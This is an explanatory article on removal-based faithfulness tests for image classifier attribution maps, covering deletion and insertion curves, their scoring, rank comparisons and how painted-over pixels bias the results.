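# Patch removal as a faithfulness test for image classifier explanations

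## Attribution maps, faithfulness and the idea of removing part of an image

Patch removal tests explanations of image classifiers. An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "husky" or "tennis ball". The network learns its rules from labelled pictures, often more than a million, and these rules are spread over millions of numbers that no one can read directly. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain one decision at a time, usually with a heat map over the picture that is brightest over the regions the method rates as most important. Patch removal checks the map by taking away the highest-ranked regions and running the classifier again to see whether its decision changes.

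The test is appealing mainly because no one has to judge whether the heat map looks right. However, it isn't obvious what it means to take away part of a grid of pixels. Much of the work on these tests concerns that problem and whether the Vision Transformer, a newer kind of network, avoids it.

### What a classifier outputs

A classifier computes one number for each class it can name. These numbers are the logits. They can take any value, and a higher logit means more evidence for the class. ImageNet, the photo collection that most experiments in this field use, has 1,000 classes, so a network trained on it produces 1,000 logits per picture. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

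probability of class c = exp(logit of c) ÷ the sum of exp(logit) over all classes

A removal test that tracks a class's probability mixes the loss of evidence for that class with gains for the others, because the softmax denominator depends on every class's logit. Take a network with two classes and logits of 5 for "wolf" and 3 for "husky", which give "wolf" a probability of 0.88. If a change to the picture raises the "husky" logit to 5 and leaves the "wolf" logit alone, the probability of "wolf" drops to 0.50. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits when they generated images to maximise a class, because an optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the logits of the other classes.

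### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives each pixel or patch of an image a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the classifier's output. A patch is a square block of pixels, commonly 16 by 16. Each map is for one image and one class, so a photo of a dog with a ball has one map for "pomeranian" and a different one for "tennis ball". An image at the common input size of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels to score, or 196 patches of 16 by 16.

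For a linear classifier, the attribution map follows directly from the weights and pixel values. The logit is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, so the first pixel contributes w₁x₁, and all the contributions plus the constant b add up to the logit. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel on the output depends on the values of the others. There is no obvious way to divide the output among the pixels, and attribution methods use different rules to do it.

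Nine of them recur in this literature. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) together give formulas for all nine.

- Gradient saliency, from Simonyan and colleagues, scores a pixel by how fast the class logit changes when the pixel changes slightly.
- Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), adds up the gradients along a straight path from a reference image, such as an all-black one, to the real image, and scales the result by the difference between the two.
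- SmoothGrad, from the paper *SmoothGrad* (2017), averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image.
- Grad-CAM takes the grids of features in a late layer, weights each grid by its average gradient for the class, sums them and keeps the positive part.
- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, greys out random subsets of regions, records the outputs and fits a small linear model whose weights become the scores.
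- RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, each weighted by the class score of the masked image.
- Occlusion, from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slides a grey square over the image and records how far the class probability falls at each position.
- Attention rollout, which works only on transformers, combines the weights with which successive layers mix information between patches, and estimates from them how much of each patch reaches the output.
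- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total the same until it arrives at the pixels.

LIME, RISE and occlusion build their maps by hiding parts of the image. A removal test evaluates the maps with much the same operation, so it may favour these methods.

The maps these rules produce can look very different. Samek and colleagues ran occlusion, relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients on the same correctly classified ImageNet photos. Occlusion gave coarse regions, while Integrated Gradients gave a fine speckle of evidence for and against the class. The researchers used the size of each map's compressed image file as a rough measure of its detail. For VGG-16, a well-known convolutional network, the files averaged 698 bytes for occlusion, 1,828 for relevance propagation and 5,795 for Integrated Gradients.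 Someone who wants to know why the network labelled a photo as it did therefore has to choose among several answers.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Choosing a map by eye can mislead, because the map that picks out the animal may not show what the classifier used. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, a simple classifier was trained on features from Google's Inception network, using 20 photos selected so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose. It therefore labelled a husky on snow a wolf, and the explanation for that mistake marks the snow.

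That map correctly shows what this classifier used, even though it wouldn't help anyone recognize a husky. A map that highlighted the ears and muzzle would have looked sensible but been wrong about the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the usual terms for this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. An attribution map is faithful to the extent that its scores match what the classifier used.

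The snow map was also the useful one. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students looked at the same ten photos both times, so the second look may explain some of the change, but probably not most of it.

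Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the distinction that a test of faithfulness should never involve human judgement. Anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They worry about a court judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with a convincing but false account of how the model arrived at it.

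Their rule is also a reason to doubt some automatic scores. The Pointing Game, which Nishankar and colleagues report, counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the labelled object. No human views the map, but the score still depends on whether it highlights what a person would expect, so the snow map would probably score a miss.

Samek and colleagues point out that it is generally impossible to collect correct explanations of a deep network to compare others against, because an expert would first have to know how the network decides. Correct explanations are easier to get for small models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews so that each model used at most ten features for any review, then checked how many of those features an explanation recovered. LIME recovered more than 90%. This is good evidence about LIME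 on small text models, but it doesn't carry over to a network that classifies photos. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis about text models, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, where different proxies rest on different assumptions.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will be wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for measuring that degree instead of searching for a counterexample to each method.

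### The reasoning behind removal

Without a known correct map to compare against, researchers test a consequence of faithfulness. If the classifier relied on a region, removing it should change the output. For the misclassified husky, covering the snow should lower the "wolf" score, while covering the animal should make little difference.

In an early demonstration, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square over a photo of a pomeranian with a ball. The top label stayed "pomeranian" at most positions. When the square hid the dog's face but not the ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball". Jacovi and Goldberg call the general form of this test erasure. They also describe the reverse test, in which the experimenter erases the parts that the explanation ranks lowest and expects the decision to stay the same.

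Two things can go wrong. First, the region may be redundant. Suppose snow lies on both sides of the husky and either side is enough for the classifier to output "wolf". In the simplest version, the logit is the larger of two numbers, a for the left side and b for the right, both equal to 1. Removing either side alone leaves the logit at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Removing one region at a time would therefore make both sides appear irrelevant, although together they determine the logit.

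In their experiment on product reviews, Ribeiro and colleagues also tried removing features greedily, one at a time. This did badly on decision trees because changing a single feature often had no effect on the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg list the independence of different parts of the input among the assumptions behind heat maps, but decline to endorse it. Removing regions cumulatively helps somewhat, since the output falls once the last copy of the evidence is gone.

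Removing part of an image may also disturb the classifier. Pixels can't be deleted the way words can be deleted from a sentence, so the experimenter replaces them with black, grey, noise or a blur, which the network processes like any other part of the picture. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call the resulting shift in predictions missingness bias. The pomeranian example is reassuring here because the new label named something that was in the photo. If it had named an object that wasn't there, the probability of "pomeranian" would still have fallen, but the fall would have been weak evidence that the classifier relied on the dog's face.

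Because of redundancy, a classifier may have used a region even if removing it doesn't change the output. The output may also change only because the edit disturbed the network, and a result from Samek and colleagues shows that such changes can be hard to interpret. They removed the top 10% of pixels, as ranked by Integrated Gradients, from a photo of a Greater Swiss mountain dog, and filled the gaps with a simple inpainting algorithm to avoid visible artefacts. The class score lost most of its value, although the photo looked almost intact. They interpret the edited photo as an adversarial example, an image that a barely visible change pushes to the wrong output. The drop in the score is consistent both with the network relying on those pixels and with the edit disturbing it.

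Redundancy comes from the classifier and the image, so a better way of deleting pixels won't get rid of it. Disturbance depends on how the experimenter removes a region, and the available methods depend on how the network takes in an image.

### Convolutional networks and Vision Transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters over a full grid of pixels. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first layer moves 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels across a 224 by 224 image, two pixels at a time, and each filter produces a grid of its responses at every position. Later layers filter those grids in turn, and the last layer gives the class probabilities. A filter needs a number in every cell it covers, so an experimenter can't delete part of the image and can only replace its pixels with other values.

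*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and converts each patch into a vector (768 numbers long in the Base model). It then adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position, and the sum is called a token. An extra token, the class token, doesn't represent any patch. It collects information from the other tokens across the layers, and the network computes the class scores from its final state. A 224 by 224 pixel image with 16 by 16 pixel patches becomes 197 tokens, including the class token. In every layer, each token can draw on any other, however far apart their patches were. Because each patch token carries its own position, the network can process an incomplete set of them. Jain and colleagues use this to remove a region by token dropping, which means removing its tokens without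 replacing them.

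## Deletion and insertion curves and how they are scored

Removing a single region tests only one part of an attribution map. To test the whole map, researchers remove regions one after another, from the highest score to the lowest, and plot the classifier's output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should fall early, because the regions that matter most are removed first. To compare explanation methods, researchers average the area under this curve over many images.

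### From single pixels to regions

The procedure began as pixel flipping. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, tested their new method on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They scaled the pixels to run from −1 for white to 1 for black, so multiplying a pixel by −1 swapped ink and blank paper. On about 2,000 threes and fours, flipping the highest-scoring pixels first made the classifier's score for the correct digit fall sharply, while flipping the pixels with scores closest to zero lowered it slowly.

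Bach and colleagues decided not to compare their maps with the outline of the digit, because some of the highest-scoring pixels were blank and would have been counted as errors. The gap on the left side of a 3, for example, is part of the evidence that it isn't an 8, and flipping the highest-scoring pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8.

Flipping works on MNIST because nearly every pixel is either very dark or very light. Photos have no such natural opposite. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, adapted the test to photos and called it region perturbation. They divided each photo into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by their scores and filled them with random colours, starting with the highest-ranked. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the photo, and computed the average drop in the class score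 f:

average drop = [(f₀ − f₀) + (f₀ − f₁) + … + (f₀ − f_L)] ÷ (L + 1)

Here f₀ is the score for the intact photo, f₁ the score after one replacement, and L the number of replacements. Samek and colleagues called this number the area over the perturbation curve, and a larger value is better. On 5,040 photos from each of three collections, layer-wise relevance propagation had the largest average drop. On one collection, gradient saliency did worse than a random order. They suggest this happened because the classifier had been trained on a different set of photos.

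A year later, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) used the area under the curve instead, so a lower score was better.

### The deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the random-mask method of that name together with two scores that many later papers use. The deletion score takes five steps:

1. Compute the attribution map for the class that the network predicts, and rank the pixels from highest to lowest.
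2. Record the probability of that class for the intact image.
3. Set the next N pixels in the ranking to zero and record the probability again.
4. Repeat until no pixels are left. The ranking and the class stay the same throughout.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

The insertion score reverses the process. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels in the same order, highest-ranked first, and again takes the area under the probability curve. A faithful map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

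Both areas usually come from the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring readings with straight lines. With n steps and readings p₀ to pₙ, the formula is

area = (½p₀ + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ₋₁ + ½pₙ) ÷ n

Here, pₖ is the class probability after k removals for deletion or k restorations for insertion. Both scores lie between 0 and 1.

Petsiuk and colleagues blur the starting image for insertion because shapes on a plain canvas can mislead the network, such as an oval region that looks like a balloon. They don't blur for deletion, since a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The choice of replacement value also has large effects, which the next section covers.

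"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" compared four methods on ImageNet. On ResNet50, a convolutional network, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727. LIME had 0.122 and 0.694, Grad-CAM 0.123 and 0.677, and occlusion with a sliding window 0.142 and 0.662. The methods ranked in the same order on VGG-16.

Scores on different networks are harder to compare. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute better values on ResNet50 to it being the better classifier, but that explanation fits only the insertion scores, since all four deletion scores were better on VGG-16. If VGG-16 gave lower probabilities, the areas under both curves would be smaller, whatever the quality of the maps.

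### A worked example

Suppose an image has four patches, A, B, C and D, and an attribution map ranks them in that order. The probabilities below are invented.

| Order of removal | Intact | One removed | Two removed | Three removed | All removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

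The deletion score is (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.025) ÷ 4, or about 0.32. A map with the opposite ranking would score about 0.64, which is worse.

The second row also gives the insertion score of the original map, provided the experimenter fills gaps the same way in both tests. Deleting D, C and B leaves only A, which is the same image that insertion produces at its first step. Insertion therefore gives the readings 0.05, 0.45, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, with the same area under the curve. Petsiuk and colleagues' two scores don't correspond in this way, because their deletion ends in a constant image and their insertion starts from a blurred one.

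Some papers average the readings instead of computing the area. The average in the first row is 0.35. If every curve runs until nothing is left, all maps of one image have the same first and last readings, so the average and the area rank the maps in the same order. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that instead stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, and their scores can't be compared with scores from full curves.

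*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) points out that the early steps largely determine the score even when the curve is complete. Swapping C and D in the map would change only one reading, taken when the probability is already close to zero. Deletion therefore only weakly tests how a map orders the parts it marks as unimportant.

### One procedure under several names

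Researchers have independently given similar tests different names. Samek and colleagues call the two orders of removal "most relevant first" (MoRF) and "least relevant first" (LeRF). *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) uses "influential" instead of "relevant". Papers on transformers often use "positive perturbation" for removing the highest-ranked parts first and "negative perturbation" for the reverse. Top-k ablation removes the k highest-ranked features and records the effect on the output, which amounts to reading the deletion curve at chosen points.

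| Name | What the experimenter does | Number reported | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, MoRF, positive perturbation | Removes the highest-ranked parts first | Area under the probability or accuracy curve | Lower |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Removes the highest-ranked parts first | Average drop in the class score | Higher |
| Top-k ablation | Removes the k highest-ranked parts | Drop in the output | Higher |
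| LeRF, negative perturbation | Removes the lowest-ranked parts first | Area under the probability or accuracy curve | Higher |
| Insertion | Restores the highest-ranked parts first | Area under the probability curve | Higher |
| Symmetric Relevance Gain | Runs both orders of removal | Lowest-first area minus highest-first area | Higher |

Whether a higher number is better depends on the order of removal and on which quantity is reported. In the first row of the worked example, the same curve has an area of 0.32, where lower is better, and an average drop of 0.55, where higher is better. The better direction can also change with the class. Bach and colleagues computed maps for "8" on images of threes and flipped the pixels with the most negative scores, which count against an 8. Success meant that the score for "8" rose, and at some stages the network classified the threes as eights.

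The directions are easy to mix up. In the preprint by Blücher and colleagues, the labels beside the formulas give the opposite directions from the paper's diagram of the two curves. Readers need to know which order and quantity a results table uses before they can tell which method did best.

Accuracy and probability can also respond differently to the same removal. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) tracks accuracy, the share of images that the network labels correctly, while masking between 10% and 90% of the pixels. Accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes. In the worked example, removing A has the largest single effect, cutting the probability from 0.90 to 0.50. An accuracy curve would miss this drop if every other class stayed below 0.50, because the predicted label would stay the same.

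### Why researchers use both orders

Positive perturbation, which removes the highest-ranked parts first, is a weak test of the bottom of the ranking. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) compares a new method with an older one, GAE, and discusses a picture that contains both the target object and a zebra, which belongs to a competing class. The two methods did about equally well in positive perturbation. GAE gave the background and the competing class positive scores, but positive perturbation can't expose this mistake as long as those scores stay below the target object's. The new method gave the zebra negative scores, so it was removed first in negative perturbation, which starts with the lowest-ranked parts, and the new method did clearly better on that test.

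The two orders can also favour different methods. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* found that methods tied in one order but not in the other, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) reports a sharper split. For the predicted class, its method beat the existing one in negative perturbation by an average of 3.97 points across three network sizes. In positive perturbation, it fell behind in half the cases, by at most 1.2 points.

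According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion and insertion also favor different maps, with sharper ones doing better on deletion and more spread-out ones on insertion. The paper recommends deletion because its early images stay close to the original photo, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary canvas far from it. The argument is reasonable, although the paper's own method was strongest on deletion and RISE was strongest on insertion.

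Blücher and colleagues calculate Symmetric Relevance Gain by subtracting the area under the curve for removing the highest-ranked parts first from the area for removing the lowest-ranked parts first. In the worked example, that gives 0.644 − 0.319 = 0.325. A random ranking should score near zero on average, because its reverse is also random. Samek and colleagues had already proposed nearly the same quantity in 2015, as the area between the two perturbation curves, and used it to compare ways of replacing pixels. Blücher and colleagues argue that the subtraction removes much of the replacement method's influence, and report consistent rankings across 40 ways of hiding regions.

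In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025) extend the idea to other quality scores by subtracting the score of the reversed map. They do this because a score alone can't show whether a map is good for a particular image. Two maps may have identical scores even though one is better than nearly every possible ranking of its image and the other is only average.

### Redundant evidence

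In the worked example, every removal lowered the probability. Now suppose A and B contain the same evidence, like the snow on both sides of the husky. The probability is 0.90 while at least one of them is visible and 0.05 when both are gone, and C and D don't affect it. Under the ranking A, B, C, D, removing A changes nothing, and the deletion curve is 0.90, 0.90, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05.

Three possible maps of this image have the following scores, with the same replacement for deletion and insertion:

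| Ranking in the map | Deletion score | Insertion score | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.425 |
| A, C, D, B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0 |
| C, D, A, B | 0.79 | 0.37 | −0.425 |

The deletion score is the same for a map that finds one of the two copies (A, C, D, B) and a map that puts both irrelevant patches first (C, D, A, B), because in both cases the last copy isn't removed until the final step. The insertion score differs between those two maps, but it is the same for the map that finds both copies and the map that finds only one, since restoring A is enough to bring the probability back to 0.90. Only the difference between the scores, which here equals Symmetric Relevance Gain, ranks all three maps by how many copies they put ahead of the irrelevant patches.

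This is a good reason to report both orders, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores, not their sizes. A and B are interchangeable in this image, so a faithful map would give them equal scores. But the rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D have identical results in all of these tests, and so would a map that scored A at 0.9 and B at 0.2, as long as C and D scored lower still.

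### Comparing two rankings of methods

Researchers use these scores mainly to rank explanation methods. A rank correlation measures how similar the rankings from two tests are. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, and is 0 when they are unrelated.

Kendall's version, written τ, counts pairs of methods:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

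Suppose one test ranks four methods RISE, LIME, Grad-CAM, occlusion, and a second test ranks them RISE, Grad-CAM, LIME, occlusion. There are six pairs. The tests agree on five and disagree only on LIME and Grad-CAM, so τ = (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Spearman's version, written ρ, uses the differences d between each method's two positions:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (m × (m² − 1))

where m is the number of methods. LIME and Grad-CAM each move by one place, so the sum is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 60, or 0.80. The two versions give different numbers for the same pair of rankings, so a paper has to name the one it uses.

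The agreement varies across published results. In Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison, deletion and insertion ranked the four methods identically on both networks, so τ is 1. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* compares six methods, and its positive and negative tests for the predicted class order 13 of the 15 pairs the same way, for a τ of 0.73. Blücher and colleagues give an example with three methods in which Integrated Gradients ranks best when they remove the most influential regions first and worst when they remove the least influential first, for a τ of −0.33.

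These correlations rest on very few methods. With four methods, swapping two neighbours lowers τ from 1 to 0.67, and two random rankings have a 1 in 24 chance of agreeing perfectly. A rank correlation also ignores how far apart the methods' scores are. On VGG-16, the insertion scores of LIME and Grad-CAM were 0.6167 and 0.6149, so a swap between them would hardly matter. It would still lower τ as much as a swap between neighbours with very different scores.

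Eiras-Franco and colleagues ranked explanations instead of methods, so they could compare far more of them. For a small dataset with ten variables, they scored all 3,628,800 possible rankings. Subtracting the score of the reversed ranking kept 85% of pairs in their original order, for a τ of about 0.7. Comparing each ranking with random ones instead required more than six random rankings to do as well. The subtraction therefore improves the score with little extra computation, but it changes some of the results.

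### What a good score leaves open

A good deletion score means that removing the parts a map ranks highest lowers the output quickly. The drop may come from the edit itself and not from the loss of evidence, as the previous section explained. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible, and a map might achieve that by highlighting pixels where the network is fragile. In a later review, Samek and colleagues attribute such fragility partly to the large number of pixels in an image, because small effects of single pixels can add up to a large change in the output.

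The scores may also fail to measure whether a map responds properly to the class it is meant to explain. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maess, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) separates two properties of an explanation method, which are stability, meaning that its maps are not noisy, and target sensitivity, meaning that they differ between classes. A method that spreads its attribution scores evenly over every image would be perfectly stable but useless, because its maps would not differ between classes. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and ImageNet, pixel flipping only partly captured the trade-off between the two properties.

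Fel's 2025 thesis reviews the finding that deletion, insertion and μFidelity scores are poor predictors of whether attribution maps help people. μFidelity, a related test, removes random groups of pixels and measures how well the drop in the model's output correlates with the sum of the removed pixels' attribution scores.

Faithfulness and usefulness are separate properties, so this finding doesn't count against the three scores as tests of faithfulness. A map of scattered pixels could mark exactly what a network used and still mean nothing to a person. Even a compact bright patch over a dog's muzzle doesn't show whether the network used its colour, shape or texture. The map of the husky on snow helped students because they could see at once what it marked and why that was a problem. A hospital choosing a heat map method to help its doctors catch a classifier's mistakes would have to test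 the maps with doctors, because the method with the best deletion score might not help them most.

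## Why painted-over pixels mislead a classifier

A convolutional network filters painted-over pixels like any others, so a black square hides part of the image and also adds new visual content. If the class score then falls, the square itself may have caused some of the drop.

### How a black square affects the network

A filter multiplies the pixel values it covers by its weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. A filter with the weights −1 and +1 and a bias of zero subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. On a row of six grey fur pixels, all with a brightness of 0.6, its output is zero everywhere. If an experimenter blackens the middle two pixels, the output becomes 0, −0.6, 0, 0.6, 0. The two nonzero values are strong edges that weren't in the original fur. Trained networks usually have many edge filters in their first layer.

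Inside the square, the output depends only on the paint. If the pixels are zero, every product is zero and only the bias remains. The bias needn't be zero, which is one reason Jain and colleagues consider black an arbitrary choice. "Zero" is also ambiguous, because many networks first subtract the average colour of the training photos, which makes black clearly negative and the average colour zero. Setting pixels to zero before that step paints them black, and doing it afterwards paints them the average colour.

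A painted patch also changes the network's responses to the visible pixels around it. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first-layer filters are 7 by 7 pixels and move two pixels at a time, so a black patch of 16 by 16 pixels overlaps each filter at 121 positions. The filter covers only paint at 25 of these positions and a mixture of paint and photo at the other 96.

Later layers combine neighbouring responses and spread the change further. A layer of 3 by 3 filters extends the change by one position in every direction, and layers that shrink the grid make each position represent a larger part of the photo. Deep in the network, the straight edges, corners and flat areas of several black squares can together act as evidence for an object with those features. Jain and colleagues found that blacking out patches pushed a ResNet-50 towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton".

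Photos with rows of black squares are rare in the training data, so training does little to make the network handle them sensibly. Such photos are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they are unlike the images the network learned from. The network still computes logits for them, but those logits may not reflect how it treats ordinary photos. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that traces behaviour on such inputs partly to the random weights a network had before training.

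Whether an altered photo is out of distribution also depends on the network, so you can't tell from the photo alone. Blücher and colleagues covered parts of ImageNet photos with the average colour and tested two ResNet-50 networks with the same architecture but different training. The standard network's confidence in the original class soon fell. The other network's training had included many kinds of artificially altered images, and its confidence in the correct class stayed high even when much of the photo was covered.

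### Missingness bias and its measure

Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a classifier's predictions towards particular classes, caused by the way an experimenter removes a region rather than by the loss of its content. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labelled "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant regions, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Predictions on other scans also shifted towards "healthy", even when the researchers avoided blacking out the central patches, which were the most likely to contain a tumour. Their classifier was a Vision Transformer, so the problem isn't limited to convolutional networks.

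To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the classifier predicts each class on altered and on clean images:

missingness bias = the sum over all classes c of q(c) × ln(q(c) ÷ p(c))

Here p(c) is the share of clean images that the classifier assigns to class c, and q(c) is the same share for altered images. The experimenter alters an image by removing each region with a fixed probability. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more.

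Suppose a classifier labels 50 of 100 clean scans "tumor" and 50 "healthy". After random patches are blacked out, it labels 10 "tumor" and 90 "healthy". The missingness bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.37.

The measure can be too low because it uses only totals. If 20 scans switch from "tumor" to "healthy" and 20 others switch the other way, it stays at zero, although 40 labels have changed. It can also be too high, because random patches sometimes hide the tumor, and a good classifier should then predict "healthy" more often. It is therefore more useful for comparing two ways of removing the same regions than as an absolute number. Sridhar and colleagues credit the measure to Jain and colleagues, whose main results instead use the entropy of the predicted classes, which falls when predictions are concentrated in a few classes.

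Sridhar and colleagues also propose a correction that multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a vector, both fitted so that the predictions on altered images match the classifier's predictions on the originals. In their tests on medical images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining the classifier. But a removal test relies on the score falling when evidence disappears, and this correction is fitted to restore the original label whether or not the evidence is still there, so it could hide some of the drop the test is supposed to measure.

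### Lost evidence and artefact

The drop in a removal test has two parts:

observed drop = drop from lost evidence + drop from the artefact

The experimenter sees only the total drop in class probability, not how much comes from lost evidence and how much from the artefact of painting over pixels. Suppose two maps of the same photo each mark the same number of pixels as most important. One marks a compact area, and removing it lowers the class probability by 0.40 through lost evidence and by 0.05 through the artefact. The other marks scattered pixels, and removing them lowers it by 0.30 through lost evidence and by 0.20 through the artefact. The totals are 0.45 and 0.50, so the scattered map scores better even though its pixels held less of the evidence.

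Blacking out scattered pixels can cause a larger artefact than blacking out a square of the same area, because the scattered pixels fall under filters at more positions. In Zeiler and Fergus's first layer, each filter overlaps a black square of 32 by 32 pixels at 361 of roughly 12,000 positions, or about 3%. The square contains 1,024 pixels, 2% of the photo. If the same number of black pixels are spread out in a grid, seven pixels apart, every 7 by 7 window, the size of a filter, contains one.

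Wang and Wang found the same pattern on ImageNet in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022). Early in the test, removing random pixels lowered the class score faster than removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Of the six attribution methods they compared, the three with isolated top pixels always outscored the three with adjacent top pixels.

Wang and Wang then tried to separate the effect of the pixels' location from that of their scatter. They took between 15,000 and 30,000 of Grad-CAM's highest-ranked pixels and removed a random selection of them. This lowered the score faster than following Grad-CAM's own order, even though the selection included lower-ranked pixels. It also lowered the score faster than removing random pixels from the whole photo, so location mattered too. The advantage over Grad-CAM's order shrank as the selection filled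 the set and its pixels became less isolated. They acknowledge that they couldn't change how isolated the pixels were without also changing which pixels they removed, but the result is hard to explain without a sizeable artefact.

### How each replacement value fails

If the replacement pixels cause the artefact, the obvious remedy is to choose better ones. Blücher and colleagues removed regions at random and measured how much each experimental choice affected the class score. The replacement value mattered most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the choice of network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

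Painting a patch black usually creates strong edges and a flat, dark area. It can also fail to remove anything, since blackening a black background leaves the picture unchanged, as Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) point out in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. Medical scans often have large black areas.

The dataset's average colour contrasts less with most photos, but it still forms a flat patch with a border, and the border is obvious on snow or a night sky. This fill is still common. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses it in a test that removes up to 90% of the pixels, lowest-ranked first, and runs a second test with noisy linear imputation, which fills gaps from the surrounding pixels.

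Painting over a region in any single colour can still reveal what was there, because the outline remains. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found this problem when masking whole objects in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Sunglasses and obelisks have distinctive shapes and are often close to the mask's colour, so a mask with the object's outline still resembles the object. Their alternative, layer masking, changes the network itself to suppress the masked region's influence. They expect it to help most with objects like these, and less when the shape reveals little and the network already handles grey regions well.

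Random noise avoids flat areas but creates edges between almost all neighbouring pixels. A classifier may also treat it as the texture of some object. Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 images filled only with a replacement value. For most of the eight replacements they tried, the network confidently predicted particular classes, although an image without information should produce nearly equal logits for all classes.

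Blurring, by contrast, removes too little. It removes fine detail such as whiskers but leaves the large areas of colour. Blurred snow is still white and still lies beneath the animal, so a classifier that relies on a light background loses very little information. The deletion score would make the snow look unimportant even though the classifier relied on it.

Inpainting fills the gap with plausible content based on the rest of the photo. Simple algorithms extend the surrounding colours, and diffusion models, which are trained to generate images, can draw entire objects. The result looks natural, but it may restore the evidence that was removed. Picard and colleagues return to the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. If the experimenter removes the snow, the inpainting model paints new snow, and it may also paint snow in place of a removed animal. They also show two very different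 masks, one random and one structured, that led to almost the same reconstruction, so the two maps behind them would have had the same deletion score.

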